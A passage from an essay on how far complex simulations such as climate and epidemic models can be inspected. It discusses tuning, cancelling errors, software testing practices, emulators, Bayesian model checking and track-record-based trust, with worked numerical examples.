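According to Lenhard and Winsberg, these three features deprive climate scientists of "analytic understanding", the ability to tell how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. They call this a form of confirmation holism. Philosophers had long pointed out that a prediction depends on several hypotheses at once, including assumptions about the measuring instruments, so a failed prediction alone is not enough to tell which one is false. Similarly, a mismatch between a climate model and the data would count against the whole model without identifying the faulty sub-model. They say that holism makes analytic understanding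 "either extremely difficult or even impossible", which are very different claims.

### Two errors that cancel

Tuning is the easiest way to see how a fault can become untraceable. Modellers tune a parameter by adjusting it until the full model matches observations. Since every model contains some mistakes, tuning can make one mistake compensate for another. Lenhard discusses parameters for moisture and clouds, which a much simplified calculation can illustrate:

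cloud cover (%) = moisture × conversion factor

Suppose that in the dry season the air holds 100 units of moisture and the true factor is 0.5, so clouds cover 50 per cent of the sky. The moisture sub-model has a bug that always leaves out 20 units, so with the true factor the model predicts only 40 per cent. Unaware of the bug, the modellers raise the factor to 0.625, and the model now correctly predicts 50 per cent even though both sub-models are wrong.

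| | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 100 × 0.5 = 50% | 140 × 0.5 = 70% |
| Tuned model | 80 × 0.625 = 50% | 120 × 0.625 = 75% |
| Tuned model with the bug repaired | 100 × 0.625 = 62.5% | 140 × 0.625 = 87.5% |

Fixing the bug makes the forecasts worse in both seasons, so a modeller who checked only cloud cover would probably undo the fix. Real improvements face a similar disadvantage. Lenhard notes that a cloud scheme with a better theoretical basis takes years to develop and then has to compete with a well-tuned predecessor.

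The wet season shows that something is wrong with the tuned model, but not which part. The modellers could get the right answer by lowering the factor to about 0.583, or by removing another 8 units of moisture, which would make the bug worse.

They could still find the fault by measuring moisture directly, which would reveal the missing 20 units, or by requiring the model to match both seasons with the same settings. Real cloud cover rises by 20 percentage points between the seasons while modelled moisture rises by 40 units, so the factor has to be 0.5, and the remaining error in each season has to come from the moisture.

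This is much harder in a real climate model. Lenhard says that a cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen parameters, most without a clear physical meaning, so there may be nothing to measure. Many combinations of values might fit all the available observations. But the example shows that entanglement is a matter of degree, since faults are harder to trace when there are more adjustable parameters and fewer independent measurements.

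Lenhard does not say that modularity must always break down, but he considers tuning inevitable because it lets modellers simulate things that theory alone cannot handle. In quantum chemistry, for instance, density functional theory, a way of simplifying the equations for electrons, became accurate enough to interest chemists only once it had many adjustable parameters. Tuning therefore makes simulations useful but also harder to check, however conscientious the modellers are.

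By contrast, Lenhard sees "no necessity" in the damage that kludges do, and he accepts that programmers can limit it by continually restructuring their code. He writes that holism comes in degrees, and the published version of *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) says only that modularity "tends to degenerate". This claim is weaker than the one he made with Winsberg, and it allows the reply that better-built models would be easier to check.

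### Faults that climate scientists traced

O'Loughlin objects that climate scientists often do trace errors to particular sub-models. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that a model's surface temperatures were too high after they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was in the components that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols. Castillo Brache also used this case against Lenhard and Winsberg in *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022), a conference paper about recent models that predicted warming outside the consensus range for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

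Lenhard and Winsberg relied on evidence from projects that compare many climate models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, collected results from 31 modelling groups. Scientists hoped to learn which sub-models caused which errors, but a review of the project conceded that the comparison revealed errors but could not explain them.

O'Loughlin thinks this evidence does not fit the argument, which is about the complexity of individual models. The 31 models differed in many ways at once, and each group's knowledge of how it had tuned its model mostly stayed within the group. Scientists would have struggled to explain the differences even if every group had understood its own model perfectly. O'Loughlin accepts that the complexity of the individual models may also have contributed to the difficulty.

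The project also had some successes. In a 1995 study of 15 of its models, Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry towards the poles. For some models, the calculated heat flow was in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The team suspected the models' treatment of how clouds affect radiation, so they used observations to correct the cloud effects and repeated the calculation. The direction was then correct. This resembles measuring moisture separately in the example above, although O'Loughlin notes that the team did not examine how each model represented clouds.

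Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the cloud sub-model caused these errors only in combination with the rest of the model, and that nobody has shown how much of the error is due to that sub-model. O'Loughlin anticipates this reply and points out that it would rule out any diagnosis, so there would be no reason to look at the evidence. There may also be no exact figure to find, because when sub-models interact, part of the error comes from the combination, like the interaction shares in Sobol's method. Scientists can repair a model without dividing the error exactly among its components, as long as they know which one to change.

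These cases refute the claim that tracing is impossible, but they do not show how often it succeeds. Scientists are more likely to publish a fault they have explained than one they gave up on, and most groups cannot run a climate model 300 times for each puzzling result.

### Keeping verification and validation apart

Winsberg also claims that verification and validation are entangled. In his account, climate modellers start with equations based on physics, convert them into a form that a computer can handle, and compare the output with data. If the output doesn't match the data, the modellers change the equations or the method of computing them and try again, until they accept the model. A match could mean that the equations and the code are both right, or that an error in one offsets an error in the other.

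Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, proposes two rules to prevent this, based largely on particle physics. The first is to verify the sub-models of basic processes separately and then leave them unchanged during validation. For example, physicists might simulate how a particle beam heats a collimator, a device in an accelerator. If the predicted heating is wrong, they should not adjust the nuclear physics sub-model until the prediction fits, because the program would then fail for other particles or materials. The second rule is to simulate the same system with two or more different models and see whether they agree.

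The first rule would have prevented the cancelling errors in the cloud example, because the modellers could not have raised the conversion factor. The rule works well when people can test a sub-model alone. For instance, the equations for simple magnetic fields have exact solutions that a program should reproduce. Pronskikh wants climate modellers to settle their cloud models beforehand too, but Lenhard objects that a cloud scheme can be judged only inside the larger model, with its parameter values assigned. Pronskikh accepts that verification and validation may be entangled in some cases, and clouds look like one of them.

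The second rule has a different weakness, which is that two models that agree may share a mistake. The accelerator codes that Pronskikh describes make different assumptions about the beam but rely on the same theory of electromagnetism. That theory is very well tested, so sharing it does little harm. Agreement between two climate models would be much less reassuring if both relied on the same poorly tested assumption about clouds.

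### Counting the paths through a program

The third argument applies to software of any kind. Programs contain many conditional statements, which tell the computer to do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. Each one is a fork, and a path is one complete route through all of them. With m independent two-way forks, the number of paths is

2 × 2 × ... × 2 = 2^m

An error may appear on only one path, so ruling out errors by running the program would require testing every path. The table is based on an assumed rate of a million tests a second, which is very fast for a scientific model.

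| Forks (m) | Paths | Time to test every path |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^76 years |

Symons and Alvarado, who draw on earlier work by Symons and Jack Horner, assume an average of one conditional statement per ten lines of code. At that rate, a program of 1,000 lines has 100 conditionals, and testing every path through it would take about three million times the age of the universe. Scientific programs often have hundreds of thousands of lines. Faster computers barely help, since a machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more conditionals in the same time.

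The formula can overcount paths, because forks are often not independent. If an epidemic program checks in ten different places whether schools are closed, and the answer stays the same throughout a run, those ten forks produce two paths instead of 1,024. If it sorts people into ten age groups using nine checks in turn, it has ten paths instead of 512. Repetition, however, can greatly increase the count. A single fork that the program reaches once for each day of a simulated year could produce 2^365 paths. Even after a more careful count, most large simulations therefore have too many paths to test exhaustively.

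However, people can check a program without running every path. Suppose the epidemic program has 30 independent forks, and at each one it chooses between two ways of moving people from one compartment to another. A programmer can examine the 60 alternatives and show that in each, the number leaving one compartment equals the number entering another. This proves that S, I and R always add up to N on all 1.1 billion paths. It does not prove anything else, such as that β is correct or that immunity lasts. This method also requires a precise statement of what the program should do, which is easy to write for a total but hard for realistic clouds.

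Sampling gives weaker assurance about a wider range of errors. If a tester picks 3,000 cases at random from the situations in which people will use a program, and the program gets them all right, it probably fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. If it failed more often, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 per cent. This calculation does not depend on the number of paths through the program.

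Symons and Alvarado reject statistical testing because they think it requires errors to be distributed randomly through the software, and that nobody can assume this. But the randomness can come from how the tester chooses the cases. A pollster who draws names at random from the electoral register does not have to assume that opinions are scattered randomly around the town. Their objection is stronger when testers try only convenient cases, or when people later use the program under conditions that the sample left out. Sampling also requires enough computing time and a way to recognise a wrong answer, which forecasters of the distant future lack.

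Symons and Alvarado's main example is Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into Google's search engine. It overestimated flu levels 100 times out of 108 in one period, and researchers disagreed about why. Symons and Alvarado take this disagreement as a sign that errors in large software systems are hard to trace. But the explanations they report are mostly about the data. People may search for different words when flu arrives out of season, and changes to the search engine may have altered what they typed. Testing every path through the code would not have revealed either problem.

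Symons and Alvarado also consider whether dividing a program into modules would help. Ten separate modules with ten forks each have 10 × 1,024 paths, which a computer could test in a hundredth of a second at the speed assumed above. Combined, they have up to 2^100 paths. Symons and Alvarado argue that combining the modules creates untested paths even if every module is reliable alone. That is true, but the new paths can cause errors only if one module can affect another in a way the separate tests did not cover. If each module gives correct results for every input it may receive, and the others send it only such inputs, the combined program will also be correct. The climate models that Lenhard and Winsberg describe do not meet this condition, because modellers have tuned the parts to compensate for one another.

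## The reply that inspectability depends on how a model is built

Julian Newman of Birkbeck College, London, thinks modellers could have kept those parts separate. Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that the holism Lenhard and Winsberg describe arose because modellers neglected well-established methods of software engineering. He favours this explanation over two others, that holism is unavoidable in any complex model and that it comes from the habits of climate science.

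Software engineers use the word architecture for the basic decisions about how to divide a program into components and what those components pass to one another. Newman accepts that nobody can follow every path through a large program, but he thinks nobody needs to if the architecture is good. Someone checking the vaccination component of an epidemic program, for example, needs to know that the infection component returns a number of new infections between zero and S, but not how it arrived at that number. Newman concludes that opacity comes from poor architecture, and that neither the size of a program nor the limits of the human mind makes it inevitable. He also rejects Humphreys's idea of computers as a new scientific authority, because he thinks a program that its own developers can't understand is badly engineered and therefore deserves less trust.

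### Debt that looks like holism

Technical debt is the errors and extra upkeep that later result from shortcuts programmers took when writing the software. Suppose a shortcut saves ten days now but adds half a day to every later change, because programmers have to work around it. After 20 changes, the added work equals the ten days saved, and each further change adds another half day until somebody removes the shortcut.

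Newman argues that early kludges build up this kind of debt, and that philosophers have mistaken the result for a property of complex models. The cloud example in the previous section shows how this could happen. At first, the modellers could have corrected the model by fixing the moisture bug and restoring the conversion factor. But if they then tune five other modules to the model's faulty wet-season cloud cover, a repair means retuning all five. A philosopher who arrives at this stage will find that the modellers can't correct any part alone, and may conclude that this is true of complex models by nature.

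Newman's evidence comes from empirical software engineering, the study of how real programs develop and fail. His main source is a 2011 study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, adds that 80 per cent of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20 per cent of the components, and that the same components tended to remain a problem across releases.

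The twentyfold figure is partly a matter of definition, since a defect that spans several components needs corrections in several places. The concentration helps Newman more, because an inspector can use it to decide where to look. But the study covers one commercial program, and Lenhard and Winsberg could cite it as evidence that faults are hardest to fix when they involve several parts. Newman also needs to show that a better architecture would have made such faults rare in a climate model, and he doesn't compare a well-structured climate model with a badly structured one.

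Architecture also cannot remove the interactions between the processes a model represents, such as clouds shading the ground. Newman concedes that fuzzy boundaries between modules may make a model more realistic, although he thinks they also make the software harder to test. Good structure can still help by restricting two modules to exchanging a few named quantities, such as the sunlight that reaches the ground and the moisture that leaves it. Modellers can then record those quantities during a run and compare them with measurements. If any module can overwrite any number in the program, modellers have no obvious set of quantities to check.

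Newman's statement that well-structured software is "not epistemically opaque" is too strong, because a person could understand each module and still be surprised by what the modules do together. In practice, it also takes a team to understand all the modules. Climate models can exceed a million lines of code, and according to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), no individual scientist fully understands a model's inner workings.

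### How climate modellers test the parts

In *A practical philosophy of complex climate modelling*, the climate modellers Schmidt and Sherwood (2015) draw on experience at a major modelling centre to argue that its methods fit within the traditional practice of science, especially laboratory science. They would judge a model mainly by its skill, meaning how much better it predicts than a more naive method, and they emphasise tests on data not used to build it. For instance, if a forecast of "no change" has an average squared error of 1.0 and the model has one of 0.4, the model's error is 60 per cent lower.

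A skill score rates the whole model and doesn't identify which parts are right, so modellers use other tests for that. The computer scientist Steve Easterbrook lists several that developers run on ICON, a German weather and climate model. The table adds to his list what failing each test would suggest.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Simulate a simple flow with a known solution | A mistake in the equations of motion or the code that solves them |
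| Stop a run, restart it and compare it with an uninterrupted run | The program did not save something it needs |
| Run the model on one processor and then on many | The result depends on how the computer divides the work |
| Simulate a planet covered entirely by water | A fault that does not require continents |
| Simulate the climate of the twentieth century | A fault somewhere in the full model |

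The restart and processor tests are especially useful because they only check whether two runs that should be identical match, so nobody has to know the correct climate to use them.

The water-covered planet belongs to a hierarchy of models, from simple to complex. Suppose the full model produces too much rain over the Pacific. Modellers can run the atmosphere alone, with sea temperatures fixed at observed values. If there is still too much rain, the error doesn't depend on the ocean module. If the error also appears on the water-covered planet, it doesn't depend on mountains either. *As simple as possible*, an Eos summary of a 2025 paper by Reed and colleagues, reports their case for maintaining the full hierarchy so that scientists can test hypotheses and diagnose how models behave.

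Fixing the sea temperatures directly addresses the worry about modules that constantly affect one another, because it breaks the loop between ocean and atmosphere. The answer is incomplete, though, because an error that arises only from the loop will disappear when modellers break it. They will learn that the interaction is involved, but not which side to change.

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it component-level understanding when modellers can trace a failure to a component. The paper distinguishes this from knowing that a model has passed a functional test and from knowing statistically how its inputs relate to its outputs. The practices that follow give different mixtures of the three.

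### From unit tests to open code

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function, by giving it made-up inputs and comparing the output with an answer the tester already knows. In the epidemic program, the function for new infections should return 45 when β is 0.5, S is 900, I is 100 and N is 1,000, and zero when nobody is infected. A failed unit test narrows the fault to a few lines, whereas a failed run of the whole model could be caused by a fault anywhere in the program.

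Scientists tend to test their programs with realistic inputs, which Clune and Rood, in *Software Testing and Verification in Climate Model Development*, consider a mistake. A good test uses whatever values would expose an error. For example, if children infect adults at a rate of 0.1 a day and adults infect children at 0.3, a program that swaps the two rates will give a visibly wrong answer. If both rates were 0.2, the swap would make no difference and the program would pass.

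Unit tests also encourage modular design, since small functions with few inputs are easier to test. Clune and Rood found that climate modellers put much effort into testing the whole model but hardly ever tested small pieces, except for code that moves data around. This supports Newman's suspicion that modellers had not adopted standard practice. It also means much of the difficulty in tracing faults at the time came from models whose small parts nobody had routinely tested.

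But Clune and Rood do not think unit tests could replace runs of the whole model. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change in the code might shift the simulated climate even if every function passes its tests. Modellers can detect the shift only with a long run, which won't show them which piece is responsible, though they will often suspect the latest change. Confirmation holism still describes these cases fairly well, although they become rarer as researchers add tests.

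Version control, which records every change to a program and can restore any earlier version, makes that suspicion easier to check. If last year's version worked, today's does not, and programmers have made 1,000 changes in between, they can test the version halfway. If it works, the fault came later, and they test halfway through the remaining changes. Ten tests are enough to find the change that caused the fault, because 2^10 is 1,024. The method works only if the intermediate versions run and the test detects the fault reliably.

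Automatic testing can narrow the search for a fault before anyone starts looking. When Clune and Rood wrote, a computer tested about ten configurations of ModelE, a NASA climate model, every night. Even when nobody read the reports promptly, they often showed the dates between which a fault had entered. But ten configurations are a small sample, since a model with ten components that users can switch on or off has 1,024.

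Publishing the code lets outsiders read it, rerun the model and see which version produced a result. Developers help further by announcing the mistakes they find. Proske, Gärtner and colleagues describe a bug in ICON's treatment of sea ice and argue that climate scientists do not acknowledge such bugs enough. A user who has only the code may not know that an earlier result depended on a bug that the developers have since fixed.

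### Describing the model in words

Code records what a program does, but often leaves out why. Ecologists developed the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol as a standard order for written descriptions of models of many interacting individuals. Modellers describe the model's purpose, what it represents, the order in which things happen, the ideas behind its design, its starting conditions and data, and finally each sub-model.

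A reader can compare two models under the same headings and notice what one of them omits. A programmer can also write a new version from the description without seeing the original code. If the two programs give different results, either one has a bug or the description is incomplete. For instance, a description of the epidemic program might omit whether people can recover on the day they are infected. Such replication is slow even for fairly simple models, and two teams that follow the same description will share any bad assumption in it.

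For a long time, papers describing climate models usually mentioned tuning only briefly, according to RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists. This made it hard to compare one group's choices with another's. Readers also need this information to interpret a good result. If two models match the observed warming equally well but only one group tuned its model to do so, the match is much better evidence for the other model.

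### Making a slow model easier to vary

Puy and Saltelli warned that very large models take too long to run for a proper sensitivity analysis. Analysts can reduce the burden by screening out unimportant parameters before they start. The Morris method, a common choice, changes one parameter at a time but repeats the exercise from many different starting points. For each change it calculates

effect of x_i = (output after the change − output before) / size of the change

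A parameter whose effect is small from every starting point probably doesn't matter. If its effect is large from some starting points and small from others, the parameter either interacts with others or has a curved relationship with the output. In the model y = x_1 × x_2, for example, the effect of x_1 equals the value of x_2, so testing from a single starting point would not show that it varies.

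Screening k parameters from ten starting points takes 10 × (k + 1) runs, or 1,010 runs for 100 parameters. A standard way to estimate the Sobol indices takes about 1,000 × (k + 2) runs, or 102,000 for the same model. If screening leaves ten parameters, the full analysis needs only 12,000 runs. But screening can miss a parameter that matters only in a small region that none of the starting points reaches.

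If each run takes an hour, 12,000 runs still take 500 days on one machine. Analysts can replace most of them with an emulator, a statistical model that predicts the simulation's output from its inputs. They fit the emulator to perhaps 100 runs at carefully spread combinations of the ten inputs, which take about four days. It can then estimate the output for thousands of new combinations in seconds. A common type, the Gaussian process, also gives a margin of error that is small near the completed runs and grows further away.

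Analysts can test an emulator by running the simulation at another 20 combinations of inputs and comparing the results with the emulator's predictions. They can use a good emulator to find which inputs most affect the output of a model that is too slow to explore directly, but not why those inputs matter. They can't use it to find errors in the simulation, because the emulator reproduces them. An emulator can also miss an abrupt change. If an ice sheet collapses only within a narrow range of temperatures and none of the 120 runs falls in that range, the emulator will predict a smooth curve and still pass the test.

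### Understanding a model through simpler ones

An emulator imitates a simulation's output without representing its workings. Simpler models can also be used to help people understand a complex one, as Bruce Edmonds, who builds simulations of societies, proposes in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*. He objects to the norm that modellers should completely understand their own models, which assumes that every problem has a model simple enough to understand and good enough to be useful. Edmonds calls that an incredibly strong assumption. When only a complex model is adequate, he proposes adding layers of simpler models to help people understand it.

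Suppose a detailed program simulates a million people in households, schools and workplaces and forecasts that 65 per cent will catch a disease. The three-compartment model, with the same average rates of infection and recovery, gives 80 per cent. A modeller could build an intermediate program that keeps the households but lets people mix at random outside them. If it gives 67 per cent, households account for most of the difference, and schools and workplaces matter much less. The modeller can now explain the result without following a million simulated people.

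Saltelli and Edmonds would both build the simpler model here, but Saltelli would be inclined to stop there unless the data supported more detail. Edmonds would keep the detailed program as the best available description of the town and use the simpler ones to interpret it. Climate scientists use their hierarchy of models the same way. This approach makes the choice between small and large models less stark than Saltelli's complaint suggests, though someone has to fund every level of the hierarchy.

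### Building a statistical model step by step

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) describe a cycle of fitting, checking and expanding statistical models. Bayesian statisticians start with a range of plausible values for each parameter and use data to revise it. Some stop there, or go on to calculate the probability that each of several models is true. Gelman and Shalizi think this leaves out the most important step, checking the model. They say that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. They check a model to learn how it is false and what to add.

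Their example is a study of income and voting in the 50 American states. The initial model was

probability of a Republican vote = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_s + b × x))

Here x is income in five categories from −2 to 2, and a_s is higher in more conservative states. The slope b is the same everywhere, so the model assumes that income has the same kind of influence in each state. If a_s is 0 and b is 0.2, 40 per cent of the poorest voters and 60 per cent of the richest would vote Republican.

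The researchers plotted the survey averages against the fitted curves in each state and saw that they did not match, so they let the slope vary by state. Suppose the true slope is 0.4 in one state and 0 in another. The Republican share then rises from 31 per cent among the poorest to 69 per cent among the richest in the first state, and is 50 per cent in every income group in the second. A common slope of 0.2 would be wrong in both. In the expanded model, rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

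That model also failed when the researchers applied it to the 2008 election and tried to estimate votes by ethnic group, so they expanded it again. The final model was fairly complex, but they knew why each addition was there because they had seen what went wrong without it. A team that started with the final model would have had to work out those reasons afterwards.

Analysts can check a fitted model with plots or with a predictive check, in which they use the model to simulate data and compare them with the real data. Suppose a clinic reports 84 flu cases in four weeks, with at least one on every weekday and none at weekends. An analyst uses a Poisson model, which assumes that cases arrive at random at a constant rate, here three a day. The chance of a day without cases is then e^−3, or about 5 per cent, so a simulated four-week record has 1.4 such days on average. The real record has eight,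 and only about one simulated record in 20,000 would have that many.

After this failure, the analyst might expand the model by giving weekends their own rate. The estimates are then 4.2 cases per weekday and zero per weekend day.

| | Real record | Constant rate, average simulation | Separate weekend rate, average simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Days without cases | 8 | 1.4 | 8.3 |

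Both models reproduce the total because the analyst used it to set the rates, so the worse model would have passed a check of the total alone. The number of empty days is a harder test of the constant-rate model because the analyst had not fitted the model to it. (A full Bayesian check would also vary the rates within their plausible ranges.) The better model still doesn't explain why the weekends were empty. People may have waited until Monday to see a doctor, or the clinic may have been closed, and the analyst would have to ask the clinic to find out.

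### Time, old code and contestable assumptions

All this takes time. Gelman and Shalizi spent months fitting and checking their election maps, but a government in the first weeks of an epidemic has to decide much sooner. Clune and Rood reply that defects take far less work to fix if programmers find them early, and that developers who write tests before code report higher productivity overall. But those benefits come later, and the government needs a forecast now. Taking on technical debt may then be worthwhile, provided that the team clears it before using the program for the next decision. It is safer to build and test models between crises.

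Modellers often lack the staff to build models that are easy to inspect. Loch, in *The natESM Journey for Improving Software Quality in Earth System Modelling*, lists understaffed institutions and a lack of trained software engineers among the causes of poor software in the field. Even well-funded teams limit their checks. Eos' *When is a climate model good enough* describes Proske and Melsen's interviews with 11 scientists and programmers who work on ICON. The interviewees test new code before adding it to the model, but usually stop testing it after that and assume it has no bugs unless the model behaves strangely or someone notices a mistake by chance. They sometimes leave a suspected bug alone if they expect it to have little effect. They called the model "good enough" for purposes such as estimating how carbon dioxide affects global temperature. That may be true, but someone who uses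 the model for another purpose needs to know which checks the developers skipped.

Newman's advice also comes too late for code that already exists. Clune and Rood call legacy code the largest technical barrier to unit tests, because it contains procedures of more than 1,000 lines that draw on data shared across the program. Their solution is for programmers to change it gradually, putting each new feature in a separate, testable procedure that the old code calls, and extracting small pieces of the old code when they can. A team can also start again. *ICON all hands meeting 2025* (2025), a report from the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ), describes work to rewrite ICON in another programming language, though mainly to prepare it for future computers.

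Better tools can help people inspect old code without rewriting it. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes a way to narrow the search for the cause of a changed result in CESM, a large American climate model. The researchers mapped how the model's variables depend on one another and used the map to choose a few to examine. In five of their six experiments they had planted the bug themselves, so they could confirm that the search would lead to it. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can trace faults in a model of this size. But people can detect a newly planted bug by comparing the model's results with those of the previous version, and there is no such version for two old errors that cancel each other.

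A more basic objection from Saltelli's side is that better programming does little about the value-laden assumptions that worry him and Puy. A climate policy modeller, for example, has to decide how much weight to give future damage. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, £1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about £370,000 today. At 5 per cent it counts as about £7,600. Modellers can use a unit test to check that the program does either calculation correctly, but not to decide which rate is fair.

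Good structure makes such an assumption easier to find and change, especially if programmers give the discount rate a name and put it in one place. Critics can then rerun the model with the rate they prefer. Good structure helps much less with omissions. If a lockdown model leaves out lost wages, an inspector has no line of code to question. A written description of the model may reveal the omission, and so may the affected people whom Saltelli wants to bring into the discussion.

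Edmonds's layers need checking as well. A simple model may match a complex one under the conditions that the modeller tried but diverge from it when schools close. The match is easier to test than a forecast about the real world, because modellers can run the complex model as often as their computing resources allow and compare the two. But if the simple model stays within 3 percentage points of the complex one, and the complex one overestimates infections by 15 points, the simple model will overestimate them by 12 to 18 points. Further comparisons between the two models will not reveal this error.

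## The view that a good track record can replace inspection

Comparing a forecast with what later happened may still reveal a mistake that two models share. Some philosophers therefore base their trust in a model more on how reliably it gets things right than on whether anyone can follow its workings. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this idea into computational reliabilism.

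They accept that long computations are opaque in Humphreys's sense, but reject Newman's claim that good architecture prevents this. They reply that good software engineers hide details on purpose, so a programmer can use a function without knowing how the machine runs it. The disagreement is partly about what "opaque" means, since Newman also wanted people to rely on components without knowing how they work inside.

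Computational reliabilism adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A single success is not enough, because it may be luck. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely tomorrow only if the machine that made it is reliable.

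### Four grounds for trust

Goldman did not require people to know that a process is reliable before they trust it, but Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to believe that it is. They identify four sources of such reasons.

They consider verification and validation the most secure grounds for trusting a program's results. To verify the epidemic program, a tester could halve its time step and see whether the results barely change. To validate it, the tester could compare its forecasts with data from outbreaks not used to fit it. The tester also has to judge whether a program that was accurate in tests will be accurate under the conditions in which people will use it.

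The next ground is robustness, meaning agreement between different models, which Pronskikh also looks for. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the country into cells linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected in the cell-based simulation because it left out most of the detail about who meets whom. The agreement suggests that the timing does not depend on that detail. It does not show that the starting conditions were right, because both simulations used the same ones.

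The third ground is a record of past successes and failures, mostly of the techniques used in a model. For instance, a team choosing how to simulate a communications network can look at which designs worked in earlier projects. This only works if the record includes the failures and the earlier projects resemble the team's own.

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge by itself as a rather weak ground for trust, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose the assumptions and decide which results look plausible. Comparing their past expectations with what happened would be one way to show that their judgement deserves trust.

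### Aspirin and human judgement

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they treat bipolar disorder with lithium although its mechanism remains uncertain. They rely on trials in which researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment. A large difference in outcomes is good evidence that the drug caused it, even if nobody knows how. London thought doctors should judge diagnostic programs by careful tests of their accuracy too. He added that theories about mechanisms in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can give false confidence.

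The comparison with drugs works best for a program that does one fixed task for patients like those in the trial. It is weaker for software that a company may update every month, since a drug like aspirin keeps the same chemical composition for decades. It works poorly for policy simulations because nobody can randomly assign countries to follow or ignore a climate model.

In medicine, a good record in one place may not carry over to another. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. The program had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnosis. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the program's American record could not show whether they were.

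John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she cannot report what happened in her brain and may be unaware of some influences on her decision. Zerilli and colleagues saw no justification for demanding a fuller account from a program than people accept from a judge.

This is a good objection to anyone who demands complete transparency from machines but not from people. It is less persuasive as a defence of relying on a track record, because courts do not rely on a judge's record either. They let lawyers challenge her reasoning and appeal against her decisions. Different judges also make different mistakes, while every copy of a program will make the same mistake in the same case.

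### How many successes are enough

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a diagnostic program fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is

(1 − p)^n

When p is 0.001, this chance drops to 5 per cent at about 2,995 cases. For 95 per cent confidence, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 successes without a failure, the same number as in the earlier example of random testing. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

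cases needed ≈ 3 / highest acceptable failure rate

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 successes. If the program fails once during the test, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to support the original limit of 1 in 1,000.

The count applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose all 3,000 patients were under 60, and the hospital then starts using the program for older people, who make up a fifth of its new patients. If the program fails for 5 per cent of the older patients, its overall failure rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the limit. The 3,000 successes are no evidence against this, because none involved an older patient. The hospital has to start a new count with the new mix of patients.

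Engineers made this mistake with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. They had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket. The software stored the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767, and Ariane 5's value was too large. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, points out that the software had worked properly on Ariane 4, and that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have detected the problem.

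### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

Some models will never build up such a record. Thompson and Smith's *Escape from model-land* (2019) distinguishes weather-like tasks, in which people can compare many forecasts with outcomes, from climate-like tasks, which involve forecasting conditions nobody has yet observed.

Forecasting tomorrow's oil price and forecasting the weather are both weather-like tasks. A weather model that runs every six hours issues about 7,300 forecasts in five years. If none of them were badly wrong, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,400. But successive forecasts often concern the same storm. If only one in 20 is effectively independent, the count falls to 365, and the rule supports only a rate below about 1 in 120. Such a record is still useful, and it grows every day.

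Climate-like tasks may involve a single forecast. Thompson and Smith's examples include calculating whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere and predicting how the euro would respond if Greece left it. They also class year-ahead forecasts of economic output as climate-like, because the economy and the models may change greatly before anyone asks the same question again. Even if nothing changed, it would take 3,000 years to match the hospital's count at one forecast a year.

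A good short-term record does not guarantee good long-term forecasts. In a chaotic system, a small error in a model's equations can grow until the forecast is badly wrong, even if the starting data were perfect. Thompson and Smith call this the Hawkmoth Effect. They also warn of "Big Surprises", when something the model cannot represent turns out to matter. Running the model many times will not show how likely such a surprise is.

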